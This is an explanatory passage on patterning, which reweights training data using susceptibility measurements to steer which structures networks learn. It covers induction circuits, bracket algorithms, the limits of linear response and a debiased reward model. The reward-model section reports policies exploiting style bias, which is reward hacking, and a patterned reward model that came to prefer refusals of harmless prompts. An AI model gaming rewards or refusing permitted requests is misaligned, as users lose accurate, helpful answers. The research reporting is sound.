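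Some targets have no solution. Suppose every example has the same susceptibility for Nested as for Equal-Count. Any reweighting then changes both LLCs by the same amount, so none can lower one and raise the other, and the pseudo-inverse gives dh = 0. If the target is instead to raise Equal-Count's LLC by 2ε and leave Nested's unchanged, the pseudo-inverse gives the closest achievable result, which raises both by ε. Reaching either target requires kinds of examples that the dataset doesn't contain.

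Targets that are only just reachable cause more trouble. If the susceptibilities were (1.01, 0.99, 1) for Nested and (0.99, 1.01, 1) for Equal-Count, the original target would require changes of ε · (−50, +50, 0), a hundred times as large as before. Errors of only 0.02 in the susceptibilities could swap the two rows, and the calculation would then give ε · (+50, −50, 0), which favours the wrong solution.

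Researchers have only an estimate of χ, and Elliott and Murfet point out that even a good estimate may have a pseudo-inverse that poorly approximates the true one. The pseudo-inverse multiplies each mode by 1/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, but it ignores modes where σ is exactly zero. Sampling noise almost always makes those zero singular values nonzero in the estimate. If the true value is 0 and the estimate is 0.001, the pseudo-inverse multiplies that part of the target by 1,000 instead of dropping it.

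Their solution is ridge regularisation, which adds a small positive number κ to the diagonal of χχᵀ before inverting it:

R = χᵀ(χχᵀ + κI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. In each mode, this replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + κ). With κ = 0.01, the factors are:

| Singular value σ | Pseudo-inverse factor | Ridge factor | Share of the target reached with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 99.8% |
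| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.92 | 3.8% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

The ridge factor is at most 1/(2√κ), which is 5 here. Strong modes barely change and very weak ones nearly disappear. The designer therefore loses most of the change she wanted in the weak modes, even where the coupling is real. In the example with nearly equal susceptibilities, σ for the relevant mode is 0.02, so she would get less than 4% of the intended change.

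Elliott and Murfet say that their consistency theorem carries over to the ridge version. For any fixed κ, the ridge inverse of the estimated matrix approaches the ridge inverse of the true matrix, in the same limit and with the same assumption of exact posterior averages. The estimate remains biased relative to the true pseudo-inverse, and the bias grows with κ. The theorem doesn't determine which κ to use, so a designer has to tune it along with the strength α.

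Wang and Murfet's January 2026 experiments avoided this difficulty because neither needed a full inverse. The language-model experiment targeted a single mode, and the bracket experiment used the susceptibility gap. The experiments therefore tested whether the equation points in a useful direction, but not whether it gives the right weight for each example. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues later calculated a weight for every training example of a much larger model.

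### Suppressing and strengthening the induction circuit

The language experiment used the two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. Earlier work had linked the second component of its response matrix to the induction circuit, so Wang and Murfet targeted that component. According to the equation, they should reweight each training token by its score on the same component. Tokens that repeat an earlier sequence have strongly negative scores. In one biology abstract, the most negative stretches were the second and later appearances of rare technical terms.

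The researchers scored each training token and used the score to weight that token's loss. Tokens that scored below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens that scored above 0 kept a weight of 1, and tokens that scored between −2 and 0 received an intermediate weight. The network still reads a token with weight 0 but isn't trained to predict it. The researchers trained four networks for each of the four conditions, each from a different random start.

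To see whether the circuit had formed, they measured where the heads attended. An induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token's last appearance, and its partner in the first layer should attend to the previous token.

| Weight on induction tokens | Induction heads | Second component's share of variance (one network each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
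| 1 (normal training) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier than normal | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier than normal, often three | 2.16% |

The attention scores moved as predicted in both directions. With a weight of 0, the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about ten times smaller than normal. With a weight of 2 or 4, the susceptibilities rose earlier but ended only slightly higher. The second component's share of the variance fell by two thirds when the tokens had a weight of 0, but it didn't increase when they had extra weight. It therefore seems to show whether the circuit is there, rather than how strong it is.

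Removing the induction tokens from the loss also changed how the heads responded to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. All three altered conditions gave a higher loss on the original data than normal training, so a stronger induction circuit did not make a better language model. The weight of 0 gave the highest loss, which isn't surprising, since repetition is common in text and a network that can't use it will predict badly.

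This experiment has two limitations. First, the component it targeted captures a balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the network, as Wang and Murfet explain, and its token pattern contrasts induction patterns with word endings. The target was therefore not the induction circuit alone. Second, anyone who already knows what induction is could find repeated sequences with a simple text search and change their weights in the training data directly, and the experiment doesn't compare the susceptibility scores with that method. It is good evidence that the scores pick out the tokens that build the circuit, but it doesn't show that a designer needed the scores.

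Growing a new structure is a harder test than blocking an old one, and Wang and Murfet tried this with the fins on their token maps. They chose the changes by hand, without using the equation. When they shortened every run of spaces in the training text to a single space, the fin of space characters smeared out. In a separate experiment, they gave each closing curly bracket a 50% chance of becoming a run of random length, up to 50 brackets. A new fin grew, with the brackets arranged by how many others came before them. This network's loss on the original text was almost the same as the original network's, so the new structure seems to have done little harm to performance on that text.

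### Choosing between two algorithms

In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to change which algorithm a network learns. The training set, designed by Li and colleagues in 2025, has 100,000 properly nested strings and 100,000 invalid ones, each up to 40 brackets long. It leaves out strings like ")(", which serve as the test. A network that has learned Nested rejects these strings, so its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is close to 1, while one that has learned Equal-Count accepts them and scores close to 0.

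An easy way to get Nested is to add some of the missing strings to the training data and label them invalid, so that Equal-Count has a higher loss. Wang and Murfet instead used only strings on which the two algorithms agree, so neither gained an advantage in accuracy. This restriction makes the experiment more relevant to alignment, where a designer may not know which inputs would reveal a bad mechanism or may be unable to produce them.

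They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 networks trained by Li and colleagues. To find the gaps, they compared the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy, all about 0.91, with the three that had the lowest, between 0 and 0.11. The strings with the largest gaps in each direction had a recognisable form:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". According to the susceptibilities, adding them should make Nested more complex relative to Equal-Count.
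- "Almost equal" strings have two more of one bracket than of the other. Reading from the left, closing brackets are ahead for at least as many steps as opening ones, as in "))()". Adding these should make Equal-Count more complex relative to Nested.

Wang and Murfet used some judgement in this step. Among the strings with the largest gaps in Nested's favour, properly nested strings were slightly more extreme than invalid ones. But the properly nested strings had no pattern that anyone could describe, so Wang and Murfet based the "almost equal" type on the invalid strings alone.

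They wrote a program to generate new strings of each type and replaced randomly chosen invalid strings in the training set with copies of these. Before training new networks, they measured how the new datasets changed the LLCs of 15 existing ones. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten random starts and ten orderings of the data.

| | Original | Almost Nested | Almost Equal |
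|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid strings removed | none | 36,600 | 67,100 |
| New strings added, counting copies | none | 36,600 | 76,000 |
| Predicted change in LLC | none | Nested rises | Equal-Count rises |
| Measured change in LLC | none | Nested rises, Equal-Count barely changes | Both fall, Nested by much more |
| Mean OOD accuracy of 100 new networks | 0.310 | 0.004 | 0.497 |

For Almost Nested, the original data produced a mixture of the two algorithms, with most networks learning Equal-Count. On the altered data, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, even though both algorithms still fitted every training example. The LLC measurements also changed as predicted. This is some of the best evidence so far that SGD avoids solutions whose LLC has gone up, as a Bayesian learner would.

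However, a designer would normally want to avoid Equal-Count, and steering towards Nested worked much less well. It raised the mean from 0.310 to 0.497, but many networks trained on the Almost Equal data still learned to count instead of checking the nesting. Wang and Murfet think the effect was weaker because the added strings were less unusual. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 were "almost equal" and only about 500 were "almost nested". This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

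The prediction for Almost Equal was wrong, because the new strings made Equal-Count simpler instead of more complex. They simplified Nested by more, so the balance still moved in Nested's favour. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for linear response to hold, as they had removed two thirds of the invalid strings, or about a third of the whole dataset.

The way they selected the strings could also have contributed. A gap of 2 could come from susceptibilities of 0 for Nested and 2 for Equal-Count, or from −3 and −1. In the second case, adding the string lowers both LLCs and lowers Nested's by more, which is what happened. The full solution of the patterning equation adds weight to some examples and removes it from others, so that the combined effect matches the target. Generating thousands of strings of one type loses that balance. But this may not be the explanation, since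 Wang and Murfet describe the selected strings as having high susceptibilities in the Equal-Count networks.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the same number of invalid strings are replaced with another kind of string. This hardly matters for Almost Nested, where the effect was close to total and the LLCs had moved as predicted, but it matters more for Almost Equal, where accuracy changed moderately and the explanation for the change had already failed.

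### How reading and design depend on each other

Both experiments started with a structure that someone had already found. Interpretability researchers had known about induction circuits for years. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet needed trained examples of both algorithms before they could measure any susceptibilities. If every network had learned Equal-Count, they would have had no Nested network to measure, so χ would have had no row for it. Anyone worried about a dangerous mechanism that has never appeared in a trained network faces the same problem.

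Wang and Murfet propose to study models that have already gone wrong, identify how their susceptibilities differ, and turn those differences into constraints on future training. They hope this could help stop known failures from recurring, but do not claim to have shown it. The approach assumes somebody can say which structures are desirable.

Reading can also help a designer who already knows which pattern she wants to remove. A pattern usually appears in many different examples, mixed with others she wants to keep. Induction, for example, is useful in almost any long document, because almost any long document repeats something. Deleting every document with a repeated phrase would destroy the dataset, so Wang and Murfet used susceptibility scores to change the weights of individual tokens instead.

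Design also helps reading by providing a way to test interpretations. A susceptibility is a covariance, so a researcher could misinterpret an association between certain heads and tokens. Wang and Murfet removed those tokens from the loss and the heads failed to form, which is causal evidence that the tokens build the circuit. Earlier work had tracked the circuit as it formed in this network, but without changing the training data.

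The researchers would eventually like to alternate between measuring the network as it trains and adjusting the data as structures begin to form. So far, they have only changed the data once, before training starts. They suggest that briefly adjusting the data at the right moment might be enough, and that ordinary data could then complete the process, but nobody has shown this yet.

A successful intervention can mislead researchers who look only at behaviour. The Almost Equal data moved OOD accuracy in the intended direction, which by itself would have seemed to confirm the original reading. Wang and Murfet needed the LLC measurements to discover that the reading was partly wrong. An intervention confirms a reading only if it changes the internal structure, as well as the behaviour, in the predicted way.

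## Where the linear approximation fails

A susceptibility is a derivative, so it describes the response to a very small change in the data, but real interventions are larger. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet replaced up to a third of the dataset, and one of their predictions failed, possibly because the change was too large for a linear approximation. A forecast can go wrong because the response is nonlinear, the posterior jumps to a different solution, or that solution lies outside the region the sampler explores.

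### When the response curves

The earlier example with four equally likely draws shows the mildest problem. The observable *A* rose from 1 to 4 across the draws, while ΔL, the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, fell from 4 to 1. With *n*β = 30, linear response was almost exact when new data replaced 1% of the old. When new data replaces 10%, linear response predicts an average *A* of 6.25, although no draw has an *A* above 4. Exact reweighting gives 3.95.

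Adding the next term of the expansion gives

⟨*A*⟩_h ≈ ⟨*A*⟩ − *n*β*h* · Cov(*A*, ΔL) + ½(*n*β*h*)² · ⟨(*A* − ⟨*A*⟩)(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩)²⟩

Each further term brings in another factor of *n*β*h* and another deviation of ΔL from its average. Linear response is therefore safe only when *n*β*h*, multiplied by the typical spread of ΔL across the draws, is well below 1. In the example the spread is 1.12, so this product is 0.34 for a 1% change and 3.4 for a 10% change. (The quadratic term happens to be zero here, and the error comes from later terms.)

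A researcher can calculate this product from draws she already has. She could also skip the expansion and reweight the draws exactly, but after the 10% change, one of the four draws has 95% of the weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that draw.

### When the posterior jumps

A basin is the region of weights around one solution. Suppose most of the posterior probability is on the current basin, but the log-odds of a rival basin rise linearly from −5 to +5 as the data change *h* goes from 0 to 0.1. The rival's probability is then 1/(1 + exp(5 − 100*h*)), which has slope 0.66 at *h* = 0.

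| Data change *h* | Log-odds of the rival | True probability | Forecast from the slope at *h* = 0 | Slope at this *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.66 |
| 0.025 | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 7.0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.075 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

At *h* = 0.1, the linear forecast is 0.07, but the true probability is 0.99. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series converges only for *h* below about 0.059. The quadratic term raises the forecast to 0.40, and the cubic term raises it to 1.46, which can't be a probability.

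Such a jump can happen without an extreme change in the data. With 100,000 examples, the log-odds rise this fast if moving entirely to the new data would shift the difference in average loss by just 0.001 in the rival's favour. With a million examples, moving only 1% of the way to the new data would produce the same rise of 10.

The log-odds change linearly in this example, so a designer could forecast them instead of the probability. To get their slope, she subtracts the average of ΔL in the rival basin from its average in the current basin and multiplies the difference by *n*. She can estimate each average by sampling around the solution in that basin. Wang and Murfet did something close to this when they measured LLCs in networks of both kinds. But she needs a trained example of each solution, and she has to estimate the starting log-odds from the free-energy formula. Nobody knows that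 formula's leftover terms for a real network. An error of 3 in the starting log-odds would move the predicted switch by 0.03 in *h*.

### Solutions outside the samples

The forecast of 0.07 assumes that the samples cover both basins. In practice researchers sample from a local posterior around one set of trained weights, which may not contain the rival at all. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, separate the two contributions to the covariance between the losses on examples *i* and *j*:

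Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) = average covariance within each basin + π(1 − π) · D_i · D_j

Here π is the rival basin's probability, and D_i is the difference in average loss on example *i* between the two basins. The factor π(1 − π) is largest, at 0.25, when the posterior is evenly divided between them. If every draw comes from the current basin, π is zero in the samples, so the second term disappears and the forecast probability of the rival stays at zero however much the data changes.

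Elliott and Murfet ran into the same problem in the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. Each site on a grid has a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to match. At low temperatures nearly all the spins align, either up or down. Suppose all 400 spins on a 20-by-20 grid align perfectly, with both directions equally likely. The covariance between one spin and the total is then 400, but a simulation that starts with the spins up and never flips them gives a covariance of zero. The covariances in Elliott and Murfet's own simulation collapsed in this way, which they compare to sampling a neural network's posterior within a single basin.

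This isn't sampler error, because even perfect samples from the local posterior would leave out the rival.

### Sensitivity near a transition

The slope in the table is about 38 times as large at the midpoint of the switch as at the start. The linear forecast is therefore worst near a transition, which is also where a small change in the data has the most effect. For example, increasing *h* from 0.04 to 0.06 raises the rival's probability from 0.27 to 0.73.

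Embryos have similar critical periods. As Wang and Murfet point out, a small change in a cell's chemical environment can have a large effect on what kind of cell it becomes, if the change comes at the right time. They propose adjusting a network's data at the right moment for the same reason. But a designer's small error in the data or the timing could also decide the outcome. The comparison with embryos is only an analogy, so we need experiments to find out whether networks have such periods.

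### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in the training of the 3-million-parameter language model that later work on susceptibilities used. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and placed a boundary between stages wherever its curve briefly went flat, reasoning that the posterior might stay near one solution before moving to the next. They then checked what the network had learnt in each stage.

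| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| 900 to 6,500 | Uses position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | First-layer heads attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the network makes better use of earlier text |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

The stage boundaries came from the LLC alone, without any knowledge of induction, so their match with recognisable changes is good evidence that the stages are real. Similar stages appeared in training runs from other random starts. The heads of the future induction circuit began passing information to one another in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the network's outputs had measurably changed. A designer who waits for visible signs of a structure may therefore miss its beginning.

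The evidence that these stages are phase transitions in the posterior is weaker. In the simplest kind of transition, the posterior shifts to a more complex solution with a lower loss, so the LLC should rise. But it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. It also fell late in the training of a second transformer, which learnt to fit linear rules from examples. Meanwhile, that network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Hoogland and colleagues say a full theory of these stages is an open problem, and that they haven't shown that changes in the LLC cause the changes in structure. They also expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, in which case susceptibilities might drift during training without jumping.

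### Influence that changes sign

If a network develops in stages, an example that helps it in one stage might harm it in another. Lee and colleagues tested this with a two-layer linear network that learnt the features of eight living things, such as a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such networks learn broad distinctions first, and this one separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and only later dogs from cats.

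While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, giving "dog" more weight lowered the loss on "sparrow", because both are animals. Once it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the extra weight raised that loss instead. The Bayesian influence function (BIF), an exact calculation, and retraining without "dog" all showed this pattern. However, Lee and colleagues chose the BIF sampler settings that best matched the retraining, so this agreement is weak evidence of how well the BIF would work without retraining results to tune against.

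They also removed "dog" for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different points in training. Removing it did the most harm to learning "cat" around epoch 3,000 and the most good around epoch 6,000, close to when the BIF was at its extremes. The critical time for "sparrow" came earlier, because the network learns the broader distinction first. This is direct evidence that the same change in the data can help or harm learning depending on when it is made.

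It isn't clear that a posterior split between two basins produced these peaks. The sampler was strongly localised, so its draws may have covered only one basin, and changes in the covariance within that basin as the network learnt could have produced the peaks.

In the language model Pythia-14M, opening brackets at first helped the network predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this soon reversed. The influence among tokens that repeat an earlier sequence began to grow after 128 steps, peaked at around step 30,000 and then declined. Lee and colleagues also trained a new copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated sequences rose sharply as induction heads formed, but the heads' attention scores had started to rise just before. In this case the BIF confirmed the transition but gave no earlier warning than a direct test for induction.

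These reversals also complicate methods that add up an example's influence over the whole of training. An example that lowers a loss by 3 in one stage and raises it by 3 in the next has a total influence of zero, even if it was essential to a structure that formed in between.

### Do measurements carry over between runs?

A designer will often want to measure one network and use the results to choose data for another. That works only if the two networks respond alike. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, studied this problem by changing an optimiser setting instead of the data. The experiments used one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. The setting was weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. From each saved checkpoint, Truong continued training both with the usual weight decay and with weight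 decay tripled for 200 steps. Truong measured the response as the resulting difference in the logarithm of the test loss.

Truong repeated each comparison three times with different random batches, using 114 checkpoints from 20 new training runs. This made it possible to separate real differences between checkpoints from the noise of continued training:

ρ = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats)

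| Steps after the change began | ρ |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.53 |

The response was therefore a stable property of a checkpoint over 500 steps, but by 2,000 steps nearly half of this variance was noise. Differences between checkpoints kept growing, but the noise grew much faster.

Truong then asked whether 15 measurements of a network's weights, internal activity and gradients could predict how it would respond. These analyses also included the runs used to develop the method. Within a run, the measurements predicted only 10% to 18% of the variation that the size of the weights and the losses did not. When Truong matched checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike, adding the measurements reduced the average difference in their responses by 16.1%.

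That improvement failed a placebo test. Truong took the part of the measurements that the losses and the size of the weights could not predict, and shuffled it between runs. This should have destroyed any useful information in it, yet 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real one. Measurements that are informative within one run may therefore fail to show which checkpoints in different runs are equivalent.

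The result does not rule out such a match. When Truong tested the method by adding an artificial signal, it reliably detected only signals about 7.7 times as strong as the relevant one in the real measurements, so it could easily have missed a useful signal of the size actually present. The experiments also covered a single task and did not measure susceptibilities. They do point to a test missing from the susceptibility work, which is to continue training from the same checkpoint several times and see whether the response to a data change is repeatable. Until someone does that, it's safer to measure the run one intends to steer.

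### Small steps, repeated measurements and critical windows

One way to deal with curvature is to change the data a little, measure the susceptibilities again, and repeat. In the two-basin example, ten steps of 0.01, each using the slope at its starting point, give a predicted final probability of 0.99. This works only if the samples include both basins, because a local sampler would give a slope of zero at every step.

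Taking small steps also requires a lot of compute. Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training, and ten rounds would take ten times that. Wang and Murfet have so far changed the data only before training; they call adjusting it as the network learns "online patterning". They acknowledge that the limits of the linear approximation still need study.

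Online patterning might avoid a jump by acting before the network settles into an unwanted solution. If the network has already settled, new data could make another solution more probable without moving the weights to it, because gradient descent changes the weights in small steps from their current values.

Hitchcock and colleagues have already tried one part of this plan. They measured again during training in both of their physics experiments, but they did not adjust the data while a network trained.

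Lee and colleagues tested the other part, reweighting data only in a critical window. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. They list six starting points for this window, from step 0 to step 5,000, but describe five runs. All the runs had the same initial weights and data order.

| Window | Effect on the induction heads |
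|---|---|
| Early in training | Formed late or failed to form properly |
| Steps 2,000 to 2,500 | Formed much as normal |
| Steps 4,000 to 4,500 and 5,000 to 5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

During the late windows, the BIF of the unaltered run was changing rapidly, in the direction that means induction tokens increasingly help one another. The BIF was less favourable in the early windows, where the extra weight did harm. This supports the idea that a designer can use measurements to decide when to intervene. But Lee and colleagues used only one random start, and they didn't test giving other tokens four times the weight. Any strong reweighting might easily disrupt early training.

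The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier induction experiment. Wang and Murfet gave induction tokens four times the normal weight from the first step, and their induction heads formed sooner than usual. They selected the tokens by susceptibility score, while Lee and colleagues used a simple pattern match, so the two experiments didn't reweight exactly the same tokens. That difference may explain the discrepancy, or extra weight in the later, receptive period may make up for early harm. Training several networks with the same tokens reweighted early, late or throughout would help separate these explanations.

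## A test at scale: removing style bias from a reward model

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on small transformers whose structures researchers had already mapped. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues applied it to a practical problem in a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models, which score answers during RLHF, tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers even when those answers are wrong.

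### Why reward models favour long answers

People can't judge every answer a network writes during RLHF, so developers train a second network to predict their judgments. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a number, the reward. It learns from preference pairs, which consist of a chosen answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt. If their rewards are *r*⁺ and *r*⁻, the loss on the pair is

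ℓ = −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The function σ turns the gap between the rewards into a probability that the chosen answer is better. With a gap of 0, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With a gap of 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

Wang and colleagues note that in open preference datasets, the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time. Length therefore weakly predicts which answer was chosen, and a reward model can lower its loss by relying on it. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF works to a surprising extent by making answers longer. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour lists, bold text and emojis, and that biased data making up less than 1% of the training data is enough to give a reward model a strong format bias. Models trained against such a reward model exploit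 the bias, because changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66.

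Their benchmark, RM-Bench, measures this bias with 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

- Easy: the right answer has the richer style.
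- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the richer style.

A reward model that always preferred the richer style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. One of the best models that Liu and colleagues tested scored 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

### One weight for each preference pair

Wang and colleagues first trained Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on a public dataset from *Skywork-Reward* (2024). They left out 2,504 pairs in which truncation had made the two answers identical, so 74,508 remained. Then they sampled the local posterior around the trained weights and recorded the losses on every training pair and on the three RM-Bench splits. The covariances of these losses gave them a susceptibility matrix with one row for each split and one column for each training pair.

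The target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. The model did well on Easy partly because style was a cue to the right answer, so it should do worse there once it stops relying on style. The pseudo-inverse turned this target into a number *s* for each pair, and the pair's weight in retraining was 1 + 250 · *s*. The weights averaged close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.56.

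About 5.3% of the pairs got a negative weight. The researchers swapped the labels on those pairs, so that the rejected answer became the chosen one, and used the weight's absolute value, instead of training the model to do worse on the original pairs. They describe this as a heuristic because it also changes how hard each pair pushes on the network. If the model scores the original chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the swapped pair pushes e² ≈ 7.4 times as hard as it should according to the equation.

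The strength of 250 is far outside the range where linear response is reliable. At that strength, it predicts that the Hard loss will fall by about 2, which is probably impossible because a model that can't tell two answers apart has a loss of only 0.69, and loss can't go below zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the equation only to predict the direction of the change. They chose the target and the strength by comparing results across a range of combinations.

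### A trade between Easy and Hard

They then retrained Gemma from its original starting point on the weighted pairs. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five training runs. It also includes a milder target from the same search and a more detailed target with fifteen losses.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
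| Target (2, −1, −2), strength 250 | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Target (4, −1, −2), strength 100 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| Fifteen losses, strength 350 | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2) and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points (calculated before rounding). Normal accuracy barely changed, so the reward model did not get better at recognising the right answer when style gave no clue. Removing a bias should narrow the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, and the gap shrank from 45 points to 17.

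The effect differed greatly between subjects. In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy disappeared (65.5% and 65.9%). In mathematics, Hard accuracy rose from 21.4% to 35.2%. In code, the intervention had almost no effect: Hard accuracy went from 29.1% to 29.4%, and Easy accuracy stayed at about 73%. Accuracy on Normal code items was only 53%, so the model may have had little besides style to judge by.

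RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the outside check. It uses mainly new human prompts and shares no data with the training pairs or the observables. The main target lowered the score by only 1.4 points. However, Wang and colleagues looked at RewardBench 2 scores when choosing their targets, so the test isn't fully independent. The five runs also shared one set of weights, so the standard errors reflect randomness in training but not errors in the sampling.

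Testing on a benchmark not yet used here would give a cleaner answer. One option is JudgeBiasBench, which *BiasReducer* (2026) uses to test reward models for undue preferences for flattery, assertiveness and appeals to authority, as well as length.

### Could a simple length rule do the same?

Of the surface features Wang and colleagues checked, length correlated most strongly with the weights. The correlation between a pair's weight and its length difference (words in the chosen answer minus words in the rejected one) was −0.23. Bullet points, headings and numbered lists had weaker correlations, which almost vanished among pairs of similar length. The weights therefore seem to counteract length much more than formatting.

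The researchers therefore tested whether a rule based only on length would work as well, without using susceptibilities. The one rule they tried, in a single training run, raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3%, so the model now tended to score plainer answers higher. It also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points, while patterning lowered it by 1.5 points in a matching run.

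The comparison favored patterning over the length rule. Wang and colleagues meant to match the scale of patterning's weights, but their formula divides by the correlation of 0.23, which makes the rule's weights change very sharply with length difference. A pair whose length difference was one standard deviation above average got a weight of −1.5, and a pair one standard deviation below average got 3.4. Most of patterning's weights lie between about 0.4 and 1.5. They also tuned patterning's strength but tried only one strength for the length rule, and they acknowledge that a gentler rule might do better. The control shows that a crude correction for length does a lot of damage, but it doesn't show that the susceptibilities were necessary.

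### The reward model began to prefer refusals

The worst side effect was in the safety-response category, where prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The reward model is correct if it scores a helpful answer above a refusal. After patterning with the main target, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy items and from 92.2% to 75.4% on the Normal items. A chatbot trained against this reward model would probably refuse more harmless questions.

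Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs with the same form, in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal. They searched the data for phrases such as "I cannot help" and compared the average weights:

| Training pairs | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.97 |
| Chosen answer over twice as long, rejected answer not a refusal | 10,153 | 0.56 |
| Chosen answer over twice as long, only the rejected answer a refusal | 2,112 | 0.27 |

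Length explains about 60% of the low weight on the refusal pairs, and the rest is specific to refusals. More than a quarter of the 2,112 pairs had negative weights, which swapped their labels and trained the model to prefer the refusal. Nearly all of these negatively weighted pairs came from harmless prompts with suspicious wording in WildGuard, a safety dataset.

To test this explanation, the researchers set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained. The drop on Easy safety-response items shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the drop on Normal items from 16.8 to 4.5. These pairs, less than 3% of the data, had therefore caused about two thirds of these drops. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly more than before.

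This is the most convincing part of the study, because the researchers trace a failure to particular examples and then repair most of it. Their success also depended on human insight, since they knew from the failed test items what sort of pair to look for, and they knew about the failure only because RM-Bench has a category for it. They didn't try resetting an equal number of other low-weight pairs, which would have shown how specific the cause was.

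The pseudo-inverse worked correctly. Wang and colleagues had asked for a higher loss on Easy items regardless of category, and a reward model that favours refusals has a higher loss on these items.

### A more detailed target

Their second solution split the observables into fifteen, with separate Easy, Normal and Hard losses for chat, code, mathematics and each of the two kinds of safety prompt. (The other kind is a harmful request, which the model should refuse.) In each category, they aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by the same amount while keeping the Normal loss fixed. They aimed for larger changes in code and chat than in the other three categories.

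Accuracy on Easy safety-response items now fell by only 1.7 points. Across the benchmark, Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7. The weights had almost no correlation with length, so this intervention was not simply a milder version of the first. Hard accuracy on code still did not clearly improve, rising by 2.1 points with a standard error of 2.2.

But the drop in the RewardBench 2 score tripled, to 4.3 points. The weights may partly fit quirks of RM-Bench, the benchmark that defines the target, which would explain better results there and worse results elsewhere. The intervention was also stronger, with 18.1% of the labels swapped, and that alone might explain the larger drop. No experiment separates the two explanations.

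Resetting the refusal pairs by hand gave an overall gain of about 1.3 points on RM-Bench, close to the 1.7 from the detailed target, and still lowered the RewardBench 2 score by only 1.4 points. However, it undid less of the damage to safety-response than the automatic repair did.

### Cheaper and larger alternatives

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced format bias in a reward model without retraining it. They generated 500 answers in two versions, with and without Markdown, and ran both through the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, then set those features to zero whenever the model scored an answer. Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, and the largest gain was 10.3 points.

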